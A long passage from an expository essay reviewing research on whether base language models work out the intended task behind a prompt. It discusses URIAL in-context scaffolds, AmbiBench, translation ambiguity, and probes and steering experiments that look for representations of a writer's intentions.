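| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL was ahead on the first answer for only two base models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, the same two that had beaten their post-trained versions in the original study. The difference was usually larger on the second answer. Zhao and colleagues suspected this was because each URIAL example ends after one reply. When they extended the examples to two turns, the Llama 3.1 8B base model's second-answer score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Some of the weakness therefore came from the scaffold's lack of follow-up questions.

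The sampling settings explain part of URIAL's success. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of zero and a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. With those settings and no examples, the Mistral 7B v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on the first answer, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. A comparison that changes both the prompt and the sampling settings can therefore overstate the prompt's effect. The rules at the top of URIAL also made little difference.

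Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the answers in the examples have to match their questions. In the classification tasks of Min and colleagues, random labels had done little harm. For open-ended requests, mismatched answers were much more damaging. These are the first-answer scores of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, with URIAL's three examples:

| What the prompt contained | Score |
|---|---|
| No examples | 6.25 |
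| Questions only | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.83 |
| Each answer moved to another question | 5.69 |
| Answers from unrelated kinds of task | 3.73 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.95 |

The document rule explains most of these numbers. A page of questions without answers suggests another question will come next, so the model does worse than with no examples. If every answer on a page belongs to a different question, a good prediction for the next answer is one that doesn't fit its question either. More examples make that pattern clearer. With six examples, the score was 7.81 with correct pairs and 2.13 when the answers were moved to different questions.

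Adding good examples raised scores, but they levelled off after 10 to 30 examples and stayed below those of the post-trained models. Adding one well-chosen example to URIAL's three was enough to match the best first-answer scores from these larger sets. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates for this fourth example, and the best one raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61. They chose it by its score on the same benchmark, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, it helped Llama but lowered Mistral's score.

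### Choosing among branches

A requester can also leave the prompt unchanged, generate several continuations, and keep the best one. With the reply marker, each draft had a chance of about 0.08 of being a thank-you note. If the tenant generates 20 drafts, the chance that at least one is a thank-you note is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 0.81. For 20 drafts from the bare request, it is about one in three. The prompt doesn't need to say that the repair went well, because the tenant knows this and can choose a draft that fits.

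Janus built a tool called Loom that generates several continuations of a text, lets the writer pick one, and then generates several more from there. Rejecting a mistake early is useful because a mistake that stays in the text becomes evidence about what kind of document it is. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* gives the example of a Victorian story in which a character takes out a cell phone. A dream or a simulation would explain the phone, so GPT-3 may continue the story by having the characters wonder whether their world is real.

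When a person chooses among a model's continuations, the resulting text can make the model look more capable or purposeful than it is, because much of the direction comes from the person even though the model writes every sentence. In one story written with Loom, the characters seem to work out that a text generator is producing them. Astral Codex Ten calls this a "rigged demo", because Janus had picked a favourite after a lot of branching and the article then quoted the best parts. Someone who picks one of four continuations at each of ten points has chosen one path from more than a million.

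A person who picks from several drafts is applying the requester rule by hand, but this only works if one of the drafts is the wanted text and the person can recognise it. The tenant can tell a thank-you note from a complaint, but he couldn't pick the correct proof from 20 that he doesn't understand.

### Rewriting the tenant's prompt in three steps

The tenant can use these devices to rewrite "Write a note to my landlord about the heating" in three steps.

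1. He describes a finished document instead of giving an instruction: "This is the note that a tenant sent to his landlord about the heating." He puts "Note:" on the next line. This closes the gap in document type, since neither another chore nor a forum discussion is likely to follow.
2. He changes the description to "This is the note in which a tenant thanked his landlord for repairing the heating." This closes the gap in the message.
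3. He adds the facts: "The boiler failed on Monday, and Mr Hale had it working by Tuesday evening. Sam, the tenant, wrote three friendly sentences and signed his name." He also sets the program to stop after the signature. This closes the gaps in names, tone, length and details, and settles where the answer ends.

The numbers in this table are also invented. A usable note must now have the right details as well as the right message, so there are three probabilities to multiply.

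| Prompt | A note follows | It gives thanks | Its details are right | Usable note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original line | 0.195 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| After step 1 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| After step 2 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| After step 3 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

After the first step, most of the notes are still complaints, though the prompt seems to work because nearly every continuation is a note. After the second step, the continuations are thank-you notes, but they often contain wrong details, such as a new radiator or the wrong day for the visit. The tenant could also correct those details himself, which may be less work than putting every fact in the prompt.

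### Who supplied the intent?

By the third step, the prompt contains almost all the information that the tenant had and the model lacked. He has stated the purpose, facts, tone and length, leaving only the wording to the model. A good note shows that the base model can write one and that it uses the information in its prompt, but not that it could have inferred from the original line that he was grateful.

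The tenant also had to imagine what would follow each version of the prompt and notice where it could go wrong. Reynolds and McDonell think the method's greatest limitation is the difficulty of designing a prompt for each kind of task, and they suggest having the model write part of the prompt. That would save time, but it would bring back the original problem whenever the model had to infer the task's purpose.

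A fixed scaffold such as URIAL partly answers this objection. Its three examples have nothing to do with heating, and the designers wrote them without knowing what anyone would ask. If a base model gives a useful answer to a new request, it must have taken the subject and much of the content from the request. The scaffold supplies the general purpose, which is that somebody is asking and an assistant is trying to help.

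That general purpose isn't enough for the tenant's original line. Given the line inside the URIAL prompt, the model would probably write a courteous note about the heating, which could easily ask for a repair. A helpful assistant might first ask what the note should say, and Askell and colleagues include such questions in their definition of helpfulness. But the assistant in URIAL's three example answers never asks for missing information before helping, so the examples make such a question less likely.

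To test whether a model infers the purpose, an experimenter would have to keep the scaffold the same and leave the purpose unstated. One prompt could describe the tenant's radiators as warm again since Tuesday, and another could describe them as cold since Tuesday. If the model wrote thank-you notes much more often after the first prompt, it would have used an indirect clue to the tenant's reason for writing. A scaffold that contains the word "thanks" can't provide that evidence because it states the purpose directly.

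## Do base models recover the task that a requester meant?

To test whether a model recovers an unstated intention, an experimenter needs to know what the intention was. One way to ensure this is to choose a rule, give the model evidence about it without stating it, and score the model's answers against it. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) did this in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* with AmbiBench, a set of six simple classification tasks. Their models date from the GPT-3 period, so the results are dated, but the method would work with any model.

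### Two features in every sentence

Each AmbiBench sentence has two features that could decide its label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor location, so if its label is X, X could stand for "animal" or "outdoors". Other sentences pair the gender of a pronoun with the presence of a religious leader, or a proper noun with a negation. Each of these six features is the intended one in one of the tasks.

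In the first experiment, a prompt begins with an instruction, followed by two labelled sentences and a third without a label. Suppose a sentence about a hawk in a canyon is labelled X, one about a director in a museum is labelled Y, and the unlabelled one is about a hiker in a meadow. The hiker is human like the director but outdoors like the hawk, so the right answer is X if the task is about places and Y if it is about who is there. The two examples fit both tasks, so only the instruction can show which is meant. An informative instruction reads "Output 'X' if the sentence contains an outdoor location and 'Y' otherwise", while an uninformative one replaces the feature with the words "category withheld".

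Tamkin and colleagues gave each model 720 prompts with each kind of instruction. They tested four base GPT-3 models and several versions that OpenAI had post-trained with human feedback. They also tested Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a base model with 178 billion parameters from AI21, and T0++, a smaller model fine-tuned on task instructions. For comparison, they recruited 51 people for the uninformative instruction and 33 for the informative one. Each person saw a single prompt, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

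With the uninformative instruction, people and many of the models got about half the answers right, as expected from guessing. Several base models did worse because they often wrote something other than X or Y. With the informative instruction, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks, and OpenAI's largest feedback-trained models came close. All the other models did relatively poorly, including davinci (the base GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters) and the smaller feedback-trained models, so neither size nor feedback training was enough alone. The human result rests on only five or six people per task.

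When negation was the intended feature, people got every answer right even without an informative instruction. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation is especially noticeable to people. A reader who notices the same things as the requester can recover an intention that the prompt doesn't state. But a reader who relied on negation for this reason would answer wrongly whenever the requester meant the proper noun and the two features pointed to different answers.

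### Working out the rule from twenty examples

In the second experiment, the instruction never named the feature. Each prompt had 20 sentences, and the two features varied independently. The model or person predicted a label for each sentence and then received the correct one. Each model again received 720 prompts, and 96 people took part, 16 for each intended feature.

Tamkin and colleagues compared the results with a Bayesian oracle, an ideal learner that guesses until the examples rule out the wrong feature and makes no mistakes after that. It doesn't need many examples. After one labelled sentence, either feature could explain the label. Each later sentence has a one in two chance of ruling out the wrong feature, so the chance that both still fit after n sentences is (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹, which is 1 in 16 after five sentences and 1 in 512 after ten.

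Every model did considerably worse than the oracle, but the ranking differed from the first experiment's. The best feedback-trained model, text-davinci-002, now did significantly better than the human participants. People did about as well as Jurassic-1 Jumbo and the base GPT-3 model curie, which also did better than the much larger davinci. Feedback training made results worse for models of curie's size and much better for the largest ones. T0++ performed close to chance.

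Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling these results superhuman, because the participants may have got tired or distracted over 20 sentences. The comparison between base and feedback-trained models also doesn't isolate the effect of feedback training. OpenAI hadn't published the sizes of the feedback-trained models, which may have had different pretraining data as well as extra training.

AmbiBench doesn't distinguish the document rule from the requester rule, because the label that best continues the list is also the one the requester wants. A high score therefore shows only that a model can work out which task the text is about.

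### When the examples agree by accident

Tamkin and colleagues also tested a more practical request. An employee wants commands that create storage on Amazon's cloud service, and shows the model two examples. Both are for people with Japanese names, and both put the storage in a Japanese data centre. The employee then asks for a third command, for someone called Margaret Richards. The employee may want everything in Japan, or may want each person's storage in a region that matches their name.

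The post-trained text-davinci-002 produced both kinds of command. It chose a region outside Japan far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. When the prompt included one more example in which a person with the same kind of name also got storage in Japan, the model almost always chose Japan for other names of that origin. The employee might not notice the problem without checking, because a real command can contain many other settings and still run.

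The tenant's two complaints to his landlord raised the same difficulty. The storage example also shows that an association from the training text can fill a gap in a way the requester never considered.

### Misreading the task or being unable to do it

When a model gives the wrong label, it may have followed the wrong feature, or it may be unable to detect the right one. Tamkin and colleagues have good evidence about which explanation applies to davinci. They fine-tuned it on 272 prompts from four AmbiBench tasks and tested it on the other two, holding out each of the three pairs in turn. The fine-tuned model caught up with text-davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight examples.

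They also fine-tuned a control version on similar prompts in which only one feature varied, so there was nothing to choose between. That version didn't improve. It had just as much practice with the layout and the letters, so unfamiliarity with those can't explain davinci's poor results. The successful version wasn't fine-tuned on the features in its test, so it probably learned to detect them in pretraining. Fine-tuning apparently gave it a better way of using the examples to choose between two features. Because a fine-tuned davinci is no longer a base model, this is evidence of what the base model was capable of rather than what a requester would have got from it.

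*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler test, in which a language model picks a number from a short list. In one prompt, the answer for the list 2, 5 is 2, and the answer for 4, 3 is 4, so the task could be to pick the first number or the even one. In a control prompt, the second list is 3, 4 and the answer is still 4, so only picking the even number fits both examples. The model picked the even number 94% of the time after the control examples and 0% after the ambiguous ones.

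The model was clearly able to pick even numbers. Calling its other answers failures is a little unfair, because "pick the first number" fits the ambiguous examples just as well, and the answers are wrong only because the experimenters had even numbers in mind. If the model had chosen between the two rules with equal probability, it would have picked the even number about half the time. It did so 0% of the time, which suggests a strong preference for position.

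*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) describes errors of the same kind in Gemma-2 2B, Google's name for a base model. The task is to change present-tense verbs to the past tense. Some verbs, such as "put", have the same form in both tenses, so examples that use them also fit the task of copying the word. When the prompt contained such examples, most of the wrong answers were copies. The model was apparently doing a simpler task that part of the prompt supported.

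### Mathematics with and without worked examples

If base models often fail because they misread the task, they should do well when the task is hard to misread. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared recent base models with their post-trained versions on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They used prompts with no examples and with eight worked solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved, for five of the eight pairs.

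| Model | Base, no examples | Base, eight examples | Post-trained, no examples | Post-trained, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7 | 73.9 | 61.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7 | 96.2 | 67.0 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 95.4 | 58.2 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 97.1 | 69.9 | 95.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 97.9 | 67.6 | 95.8 |

With eight examples, the three largest base models scored slightly higher than their post-trained versions, so a large base model can do this kind of mathematics without post-training. The small Llama base model gained 17 points from the examples but still did worse than its post-trained version, so small base models may lack part of the ability itself.

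The large base models already solved 91% to 99% of the problems without any examples, so the examples aren't what made the task clear to them. A word problem ends with a question that has one right answer, so it leaves much less open than the tenant's request for a note. In this table, mostly the large post-trained models needed examples. Munjal and colleagues think instruction tuning may make a model depend more on particular prompt patterns.

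However, the method favours the base models. Each model had 20 attempts at a problem, and the problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. The base models started each attempt with a different first token, so their solutions could vary. The post-trained models used ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.05, so most of their 20 attempts were probably almost identical. They also had to put their answers in a strict data format, whereas another model extracted the base models' answers from free text. These differences make it hard to say which version is better at mathematics. They matter less for whether a base model can produce a correct solution at all, but a requester who generates only one continuation shouldn't expect the scores in the table.

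### Can a base model tell that a sentence leaves something out?

A model would have to notice that the tenant's request was incomplete before it could ask him what he meant. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) tests something close to this with DUST, a collection of 2,123 underspecified English sentences, each paired with a more specific one. For example, "Don't spend too much" is paired with "Don't spend too much cash". All the models tested were base models except Flan-T5, which is instruction-tuned.

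In the first experiment, a prompt presents one sentence as underspecified and the other as its more specific counterpart. A second version of the prompt swaps the two sentences, so the labels are wrong. A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the correctly labelled version. Wildenburg and colleagues used several wordings and orders, because the word "underspecified" may be rare in a model's training data. Chance is 50%. GPT-2 scored 53%, OPT 55%, Llama 2 65% and Mistral 74%, while Flan-T5 did no better than chance.

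The better base models therefore carry some information about which sentence says less. To check the method, Wildenburg and colleagues used the same kind of prompt with positive and negative sentences, and the models averaged 75%. That is fairly low for such an easy distinction, so the test format may account for some of the mistakes on DUST too.

In the second experiment, the prompt doesn't mention underspecification. It includes an ambiguous sentence such as "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope", which leaves open who has the telescope, or a specific one such as "Danny looked at Andrei, who had a telescope". The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to two continuations, "That is, Andrei had a telescope" and "That is, Danny had a telescope". They expected a smaller gap between the two probabilities after the ambiguous sentence than after the specific one, but found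 no significant difference between the two cases for any model they tested.

Wildenburg and colleagues suggest that models may give ambiguous sentences a single default reading. This is possible, but the models also did badly with the specific sentences. When the continuation followed directly, without "That is", only one Llama 2 model chose the right person significantly more often than chance. If a model doesn't use the information that Andrei had the telescope, the test can't show much about what it does when that information is missing. People also have default readings, so a strong preference after an ambiguous sentence isn't necessarily a mistake.

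### Several translations of one sentence

Generating many continuations from a base model can reveal more than one reading of a prompt. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this with Chinese sentences that have two possible structures. They asked base and post-trained Qwen models for 50 English translations of each sentence and grouped the translations by meaning. The base models got a prompt with the labels "Chinese" and "English", similar to the translation prompts from the GPT-3 experiments.

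The table shows some of the sentences that Mo and colleagues chose as illustrations. Each pair of percentages gives the shares of translations with meanings A and B. The rest had another meaning or were poor.

| Meaning A | Meaning B | Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat that protects its owner | Protect the owner's cat | Qwen2.5 7B | 40 / 42 | 100 / 0 |
| A fully enclosed package | All sealed packages | Qwen3 14B | 24 / 70 | 96 / 4 |
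| The old man is getting help | The old man is the one who helped | Qwen2.5 7B | 36 / 12 | 22 / 74 |
| It protects the weak | The weak protect it | Qwen3 8B | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

The base models often produced both meanings where the post-trained models mostly produced one. For the package and the old man, the post-trained version mostly produced the meaning that was less common in the base model's output, so post-training didn't simply reinforce the more common meaning.

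The last row shows that a base model doesn't always produce both meanings. All 50 of its translations were about protecting the weak, which people write about much more often than the weak protecting someone. The base model would have been no more help to a writer who meant the less common one.

Mo and colleagues measured the variety of meanings with semantic entropy. If pᵢ is the share of translations with meaning i, then

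H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

An even split between two meanings has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, and 50 translations with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. These are the averages on the sentences they constructed:

| Model | Base, ambiguous | Base, unambiguous | Post-trained, ambiguous | Post-trained, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.61 | 1.31 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.55 | 1.30 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
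| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.23 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.32 | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Ambiguity raised the entropy in every model, and by a larger amount in the base models. Mo and colleagues conclude that base models preserve the uncertainty in an ambiguous sentence better than post-trained ones. But the base models' output also varied a lot on sentences with only one meaning, with entropy well above 0.69. Ambiguity raised the entropy by 19% to 24% in the base models and by 16% to 33% in the post-trained ones, and the post-trained model had the larger percentage increase in four of the five pairs. So the base models' larger absolute increase may partly reflect that their output varies more overall.

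### Why varied answers aren't the same as noticing an ambiguity

The total variety in the translations has two sources. Write M for the meaning of a translation and T for the reading of the Chinese sentence behind it. Then

H(M) = H(M | T) + I(M; T)

H(M | T) is the variety that would remain if the reading were fixed, for example because the model sometimes mistranslates a word. The mutual information, I(M; T), is the variety that comes from having more than one reading. A weak translator could have a high total with almost no mutual information. The variety in translations of the unambiguous sentences gives a rough estimate of H(M | T), and subtracting it from the total leaves about 0.2 to 0.3 for the base models. This result is approximate because the ambiguous and unambiguous sentences look similar but contain different words.

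Even if all the variety came from the two readings, it would not show that the model had noticed an ambiguity. If 50 human translators each saw only one meaning of the sentence about the cat, with half seeing one meaning and half the other, their translations would vary just as much as those of 50 translators who saw both and tossed a coin. A base model's probabilities average over many possible writers, each of whom could be certain. Someone who reads all 50 translations can see that the sentence is ambiguous, even if none of them mentions it.

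The reverse can happen too, as Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told models to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and repeated each request 200 times. They then calculated the total variation distance between the distribution of answers and the target. A model that always answered A would be at a distance of 0.3 from the 70/30 target. Over five targets, the average distance was 0.19 to 0.20 for three base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and 0.34 to 0.54 for their instruction-tuned versions. Each base model still missed two of the five targets by more than 0.2.

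The post-trained GPT-4o had an average distance of 0.52 when it gave one answer at a time, but only 0.03 when it described the whole distribution in a single reply. The prompt had already stated that distribution, so this contrast is less convincing than Jang and colleagues' survey experiment, in which the model had to supply the distribution itself. On 100 opinion questions, GPT-4o's direct estimates of how Americans had answered were at an average distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people, one at a time. So a model can estimate the range of answers fairly well and still give nearly the same answer every time.

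Something similar happens with questions about databases. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) tested models that translate questions into SQL, a language for searching databases, on 120 ambiguous questions each. When asked explicitly for the interpretations they had left out, the models could produce 49% to 66% of them. Even when a model could answer every clear version of a question, it gave all the interpretations of the ambiguous version only 12% to 28% of the time. A model that is able to do what the requester wanted can therefore still return a wrong result, because it picks another interpretation without mentioning the choice.

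Another way to test for awareness is to ask the model whether a sentence is ambiguous. Mo and colleagues asked post-trained models this about each Chinese sentence, and most of the models were right only about half the time. In some of its explanations, Qwen3-32B listed both meanings correctly, then dismissed one as less natural and concluded that the sentence was unambiguous. They didn't test the base models this way, so it isn't clear whether a base model that produces both translations would do any better.

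### The same ambiguous request to both versions of a model

The translation experiment by Mo and colleagues comes close to testing whether base models recover the task a requester meant. It gives the base and post-trained versions of a recent model the same ambiguous sentence, which can be translated as "protect the owner's cat" or "the cat that protects its owner". But no requester in the experiment intended either meaning, so it can measure how much the answers vary but not how often a model recovers an intention.

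Other recent experiments do not compare base and post-trained models on ambiguous requests. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) reports that, without special training, instruction-tuned Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models covered only 13.9% to 22.5% of the valid interpretations of ambiguous requests, but these models are post-trained. Jang and colleagues compare base and post-trained versions, but their prompts state exactly what the requester wants.

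The Chinese sentences could make a better test if they came with indirect clues, like the tenant's warm or cold radiators. A short story before the sentence about the cat might mention a burglar the cat had scratched, or a dog that kept chasing it. The experimenter would then count how often each version of the model chose the meaning the story suggested. A post-trained model that gave the same translation after both stories would look more decisive, but it would be right only when its usual reading happened to be what the writer meant.

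## Do base models represent what a writer wants?

To determine whether a network represents a writer's purpose, researchers have to examine its internal states for signs of what the writer believes or wants, because comparing outputs can't settle the question.

### Why a predictor might infer intentions

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives a reason to expect such traces. He starts from a model of action that philosophers use, in which a person has beliefs B about the world and desires D about how it should turn out. From these the person forms an intention I, which leads to an utterance U, such as a letter. Text then comes about in three steps:

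(B, D) ~ p(B, D), then I ~ p(I | B, D), then U ~ p(U | I)

The training text contains only what writers wrote, but a letter's early sentences are evidence of the writer's intention, which also affects the later sentences. A model that infers the intention can therefore predict the later sentences better. Suppose half of all letters to landlords give thanks and half complain. At a particular point in the letter, a grateful writer uses "thank" with a probability of 0.8 and a complaining one with a probability of 0.05. A model that ignores the earlier text does best by giving the word a probability of 0.425 every time, and its average loss on whether the word appears is 0.68. A model that has inferred the intention has an average loss of 0.35.

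Andreas makes two claims about language models:

- While predicting the next word, they sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of other people mentioned in it.
- These representations affect the model's output in the way that a writer's own state of mind affects what they write.

Neither claim implies that the model tries to give anyone what they want. Andreas also doesn't think the network as a whole has beliefs, since it learned from people who contradict one another.

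The argument from the loss doesn't establish that base models represent what a writer wants. Any cue that correlates with gratitude would also lower the loss, and some cues are much easier to compute than a writer's intention. Andreas's own sample texts don't help settle the question, partly because they come from text-davinci-002, a post-trained model. The experiments he describes are better evidence.

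### An encyclopedia by three kinds of author

Andreas invented an encyclopedia in which each article is a list of ten propositions by a single author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the sets contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles, split equally among the three types, and trained a small recurrent network to predict them without labeling the articles by author.

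The network's own articles were mostly internally consistent. An A-type author could have written 31% of them and a B-type author 33%, while the other 36% fitted only an O-type author. Andreas then trained a linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token of each article, and the probe identified the type of author with 98% accuracy.

That may be about as well as any reader could do. If each token is one proposition, and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an O-type author would pick five propositions in a row from the same set 1 time in 16, and would then look just like an A-type or B-type author. Since a third of the articles are O-type, even an ideal reader would get about 1 article in 48 wrong, or 2%. So the propositions are almost enough to identify the author's type, and the probe could have succeeded by reading a record of which propositions had appeared.

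Andreas's intervention is more informative. He set the network's starting state to the average state from A-type articles, and the network then produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text the rest of the time. The average state therefore controlled what the network wrote, but it might have encoded more than the author's type, because he replaced the whole state at once.

The authors in this experiment have beliefs but no desires. They list propositions without trying to persuade or thank anyone, so the experiment supports only part of the argument.

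### The sentiment neuron

Product reviews are closer to real communication, because a reviewer usually means to praise or criticise something. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon reviews. The network learned only to predict the next byte of text, so it was a base model, although a very old one.

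"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" (Radford et al., 2017) reports that a classifier trained on a language model's activations relied mostly on a single unit. A threshold on that unit alone was enough to sort film reviews into positive and negative ones with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together. Fixing the unit at a positive or negative value while the model generated text made the reviews mostly favourable or unfavourable, though one review in the negative group began "Great little item."

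Andreas treats the unit as a representation of a communicative intention, the wish to express a certain attitude to a product. That is a reasonable description, but the 92% accuracy on film reviews doesn't show that the network had inferred anything about the reviewer, because a supervised classifier that used short word sequences reached 91.9% on the same reviews. The generated reviews are better evidence, since they show that the network uses the unit. But the unit may still represent how favourable the text is rather than the writer's wish to praise the product, since the two nearly always go together in honest reviews.

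Andreas's evidence on desires comes from a test of truthfulness in models of the GPT-3 generation. The test used questions whose most common answer online is wrong. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised the share of truthful answers from roughly 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20%. The professor's prompt stated his aim, and the test compared only outputs. It therefore shows that stating an aim changes the text, but not whether the model can infer an unstated aim or represents aims internally.

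### Skill and character

Skill at chess is a trait of the writer that no single word in a game record reveals. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) examines a network trained to predict the next character in such records. Each game in the data came with the players' Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, and the researchers used these ratings to train probes.

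The first test used a probe to predict White's exact rating between turns 25 and 35. This was a poor test, because a probe on a network with random weights was off by only 215 points on average. The second test used a probe to separate players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, and the trained network gave significantly better results than the random one. The network's estimate of skill also influenced which move it chose in its final layers. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses probes and interventions to study how Maia-2, a network trained on human games, simulates players of different strength.

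It makes sense for a predictor to learn a player's skill, since weak players often make bad moves. But weak and strong players both want to win, so a network could represent how well people play without representing what they are trying to do.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) comes closer to studying goals, and uses large base models. The researchers used the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to find a direction in the activations that they associate with the assistant persona. They added this direction, at several strengths, to the activations of the two base models as they completed openings about the speaker's purpose or traits, and generated 400 completions for each opening at each strength. The completions shifted toward describing helpful kinds of people. They mentioned being friendly and kind more often, and a religious or spiritual purpose less often.

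Base models contain states that change what sort of person is speaking and what that person says their purpose is. The evidence is causal, which makes it stronger than a probe's accuracy. But the experimenters set these states themselves, and they didn't test whether a base model does so when a prompt hints at what its writer wants.

### Asking the model why somebody said something

A simpler approach is to ask the model about the speaker's intention. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used pairs of replies that say much the same thing for different reasons. GPT-4o generated the replies and the reference explanations, and three of the researchers kept only the examples they all approved. In one example, a colleague asks "Are you going to the gym?" The speaker either says yes and admits to having been lazy lately, or replies "Do I ever do anything else on a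 Friday?" The model being tested has to explain what the speaker intends by each reply and why they might prefer it to the other.

GPT-4.1 compared the explanations with reference answers and scored them out of 10. With a URIAL-style template but no solved examples, base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged about 6. Scores rose after instruction tuning and usually reached 8 or more after preference training. Larger base models did better than smaller ones. In direct comparisons, the judge chose the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B over its base version 73% of the time, but at 32 billion parameters it chose the base version 57% of the time.

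The base models evidently represented a good deal about why people say things. A score of 6 is hard to interpret beyond that, because a base model can lose marks by going off topic. A model that can explain an intention when asked also may not use it when continuing a text. For example, it could correctly explain why a tenant with warm radiators would thank his landlord, but still write a complaint when given only the start of the tenant's note.

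### The same message with two intentions

Kwon (2026) looked for the writer's intention in the model's activations. The July preprint, *They Infer What You Meant*, uses messages from people who share something they have made and want either recognition or criticism. In one message, the sender rarely shares such things but is proud of this one. In the other, the sender wants to hear about the flaws before publishing. Both messages end with the same words, "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."

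Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each intention and combined them with 60 objects. The probe read the activations at the end of the message, where the words are identical, so any difference had to come from the earlier clause. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on messages with the eighth. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.48, about the same as guessing. The probe scored 0.99 on the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

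This is the most direct evidence so far that a base model carries information about what a sender wants, but there are several reasons for caution:

- Counting words is a weak baseline. It can't use the fact that "flaws" and "weak spots" mean similar things, whereas a network's very first layer may already contain that information. In the post-trained Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored only 0.74 at layer 6 and 1.00 at layer 24, so later layers probably do add something.
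- Only the messages that ask for criticism contain an instruction. The probe might therefore detect that somebody has given an order. Kwon checked this by putting an instruction in both kinds of message, and the probe still scored 0.90 or more, against 0.69 for counting words. But the check used four post-trained models.
- The study has one author, the two base models are small, and the messages come from templates.
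- The base models may have seen instructions and answers late in pretraining.

### What Kwon found only in post-trained models

Kwon tested the base models only on messages in which the sender says what they want. For messages that merely imply it, all the results come from post-trained models. For example, a sender who says the birdhouse is a birthday present for their mother probably hopes for appreciation, and one who is putting it in a portfolio probably wants criticism.

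| What the sender wants | Models | Probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition or criticism, stated | Two base models | 0.99 | chance |
| Recognition or criticism, stated | Six post-trained models | 1.00 | 0.46 to 0.48 |
| Recognition or criticism, implied | Six post-trained models | 0.87 to 0.95 | 0.65 |
| To be heard or to get help, implied | Six post-trained models | 0.71 to 0.86 | 0.57 |

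The implied messages resemble the tenant's warm and cold radiators, so the obvious next step would be to run them on base models. A birthday present is an emotionally warmer subject than a portfolio, so a probe could be detecting that warmth instead of what the writer wants. To test this, Kwon trained probes on warm messages and tested them on neutral ones. They scored 0.63 to 0.83, which is better than chance but well below the main results.

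Kwon then compared the intention with the reply. When the person wanted recognition, the post-trained Qwen2.5-3B gave it only 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. Adding a direction linked to the intention at a late layer raised this rate to 98%, and stating the intention in a system prompt raised it to 93%. A vague reminder to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%.

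Three of the six models had a clear gap of this kind. The other three already followed the writer's wish at least 82% of the time, so steering had little to improve.

The steering might just suppress feedback. When Kwon applied the same direction to prompts from people who had asked for criticism, the share of replies with feedback fell from 77% to 7% in the smaller Qwen model, but only from 68% to 42% in Llama. Kwon responds that the direction is nearly at right angles to one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. He thinks the steered model responds as if everyone wanted recognition, even people who say they don't. Both explanations predict that people who want criticism will get less of it, so the drop doesn't show which is right.

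Kwon also tried 48 random directions of the same size. None had as large an effect as the learned one, but the best scored 13 to the learned direction's 14. For people who wanted either to be heard or to get help, random directions worked as well as the learned one, and Kwon reports that attempt as a failure.

### When a network doesn't use what it contains

A probe is a separate program, so it can find information in the activations that the rest of the network doesn't use. *Represented but misread* gives a clear example from base models. The task is to judge whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," are true. In all six base models, probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly.

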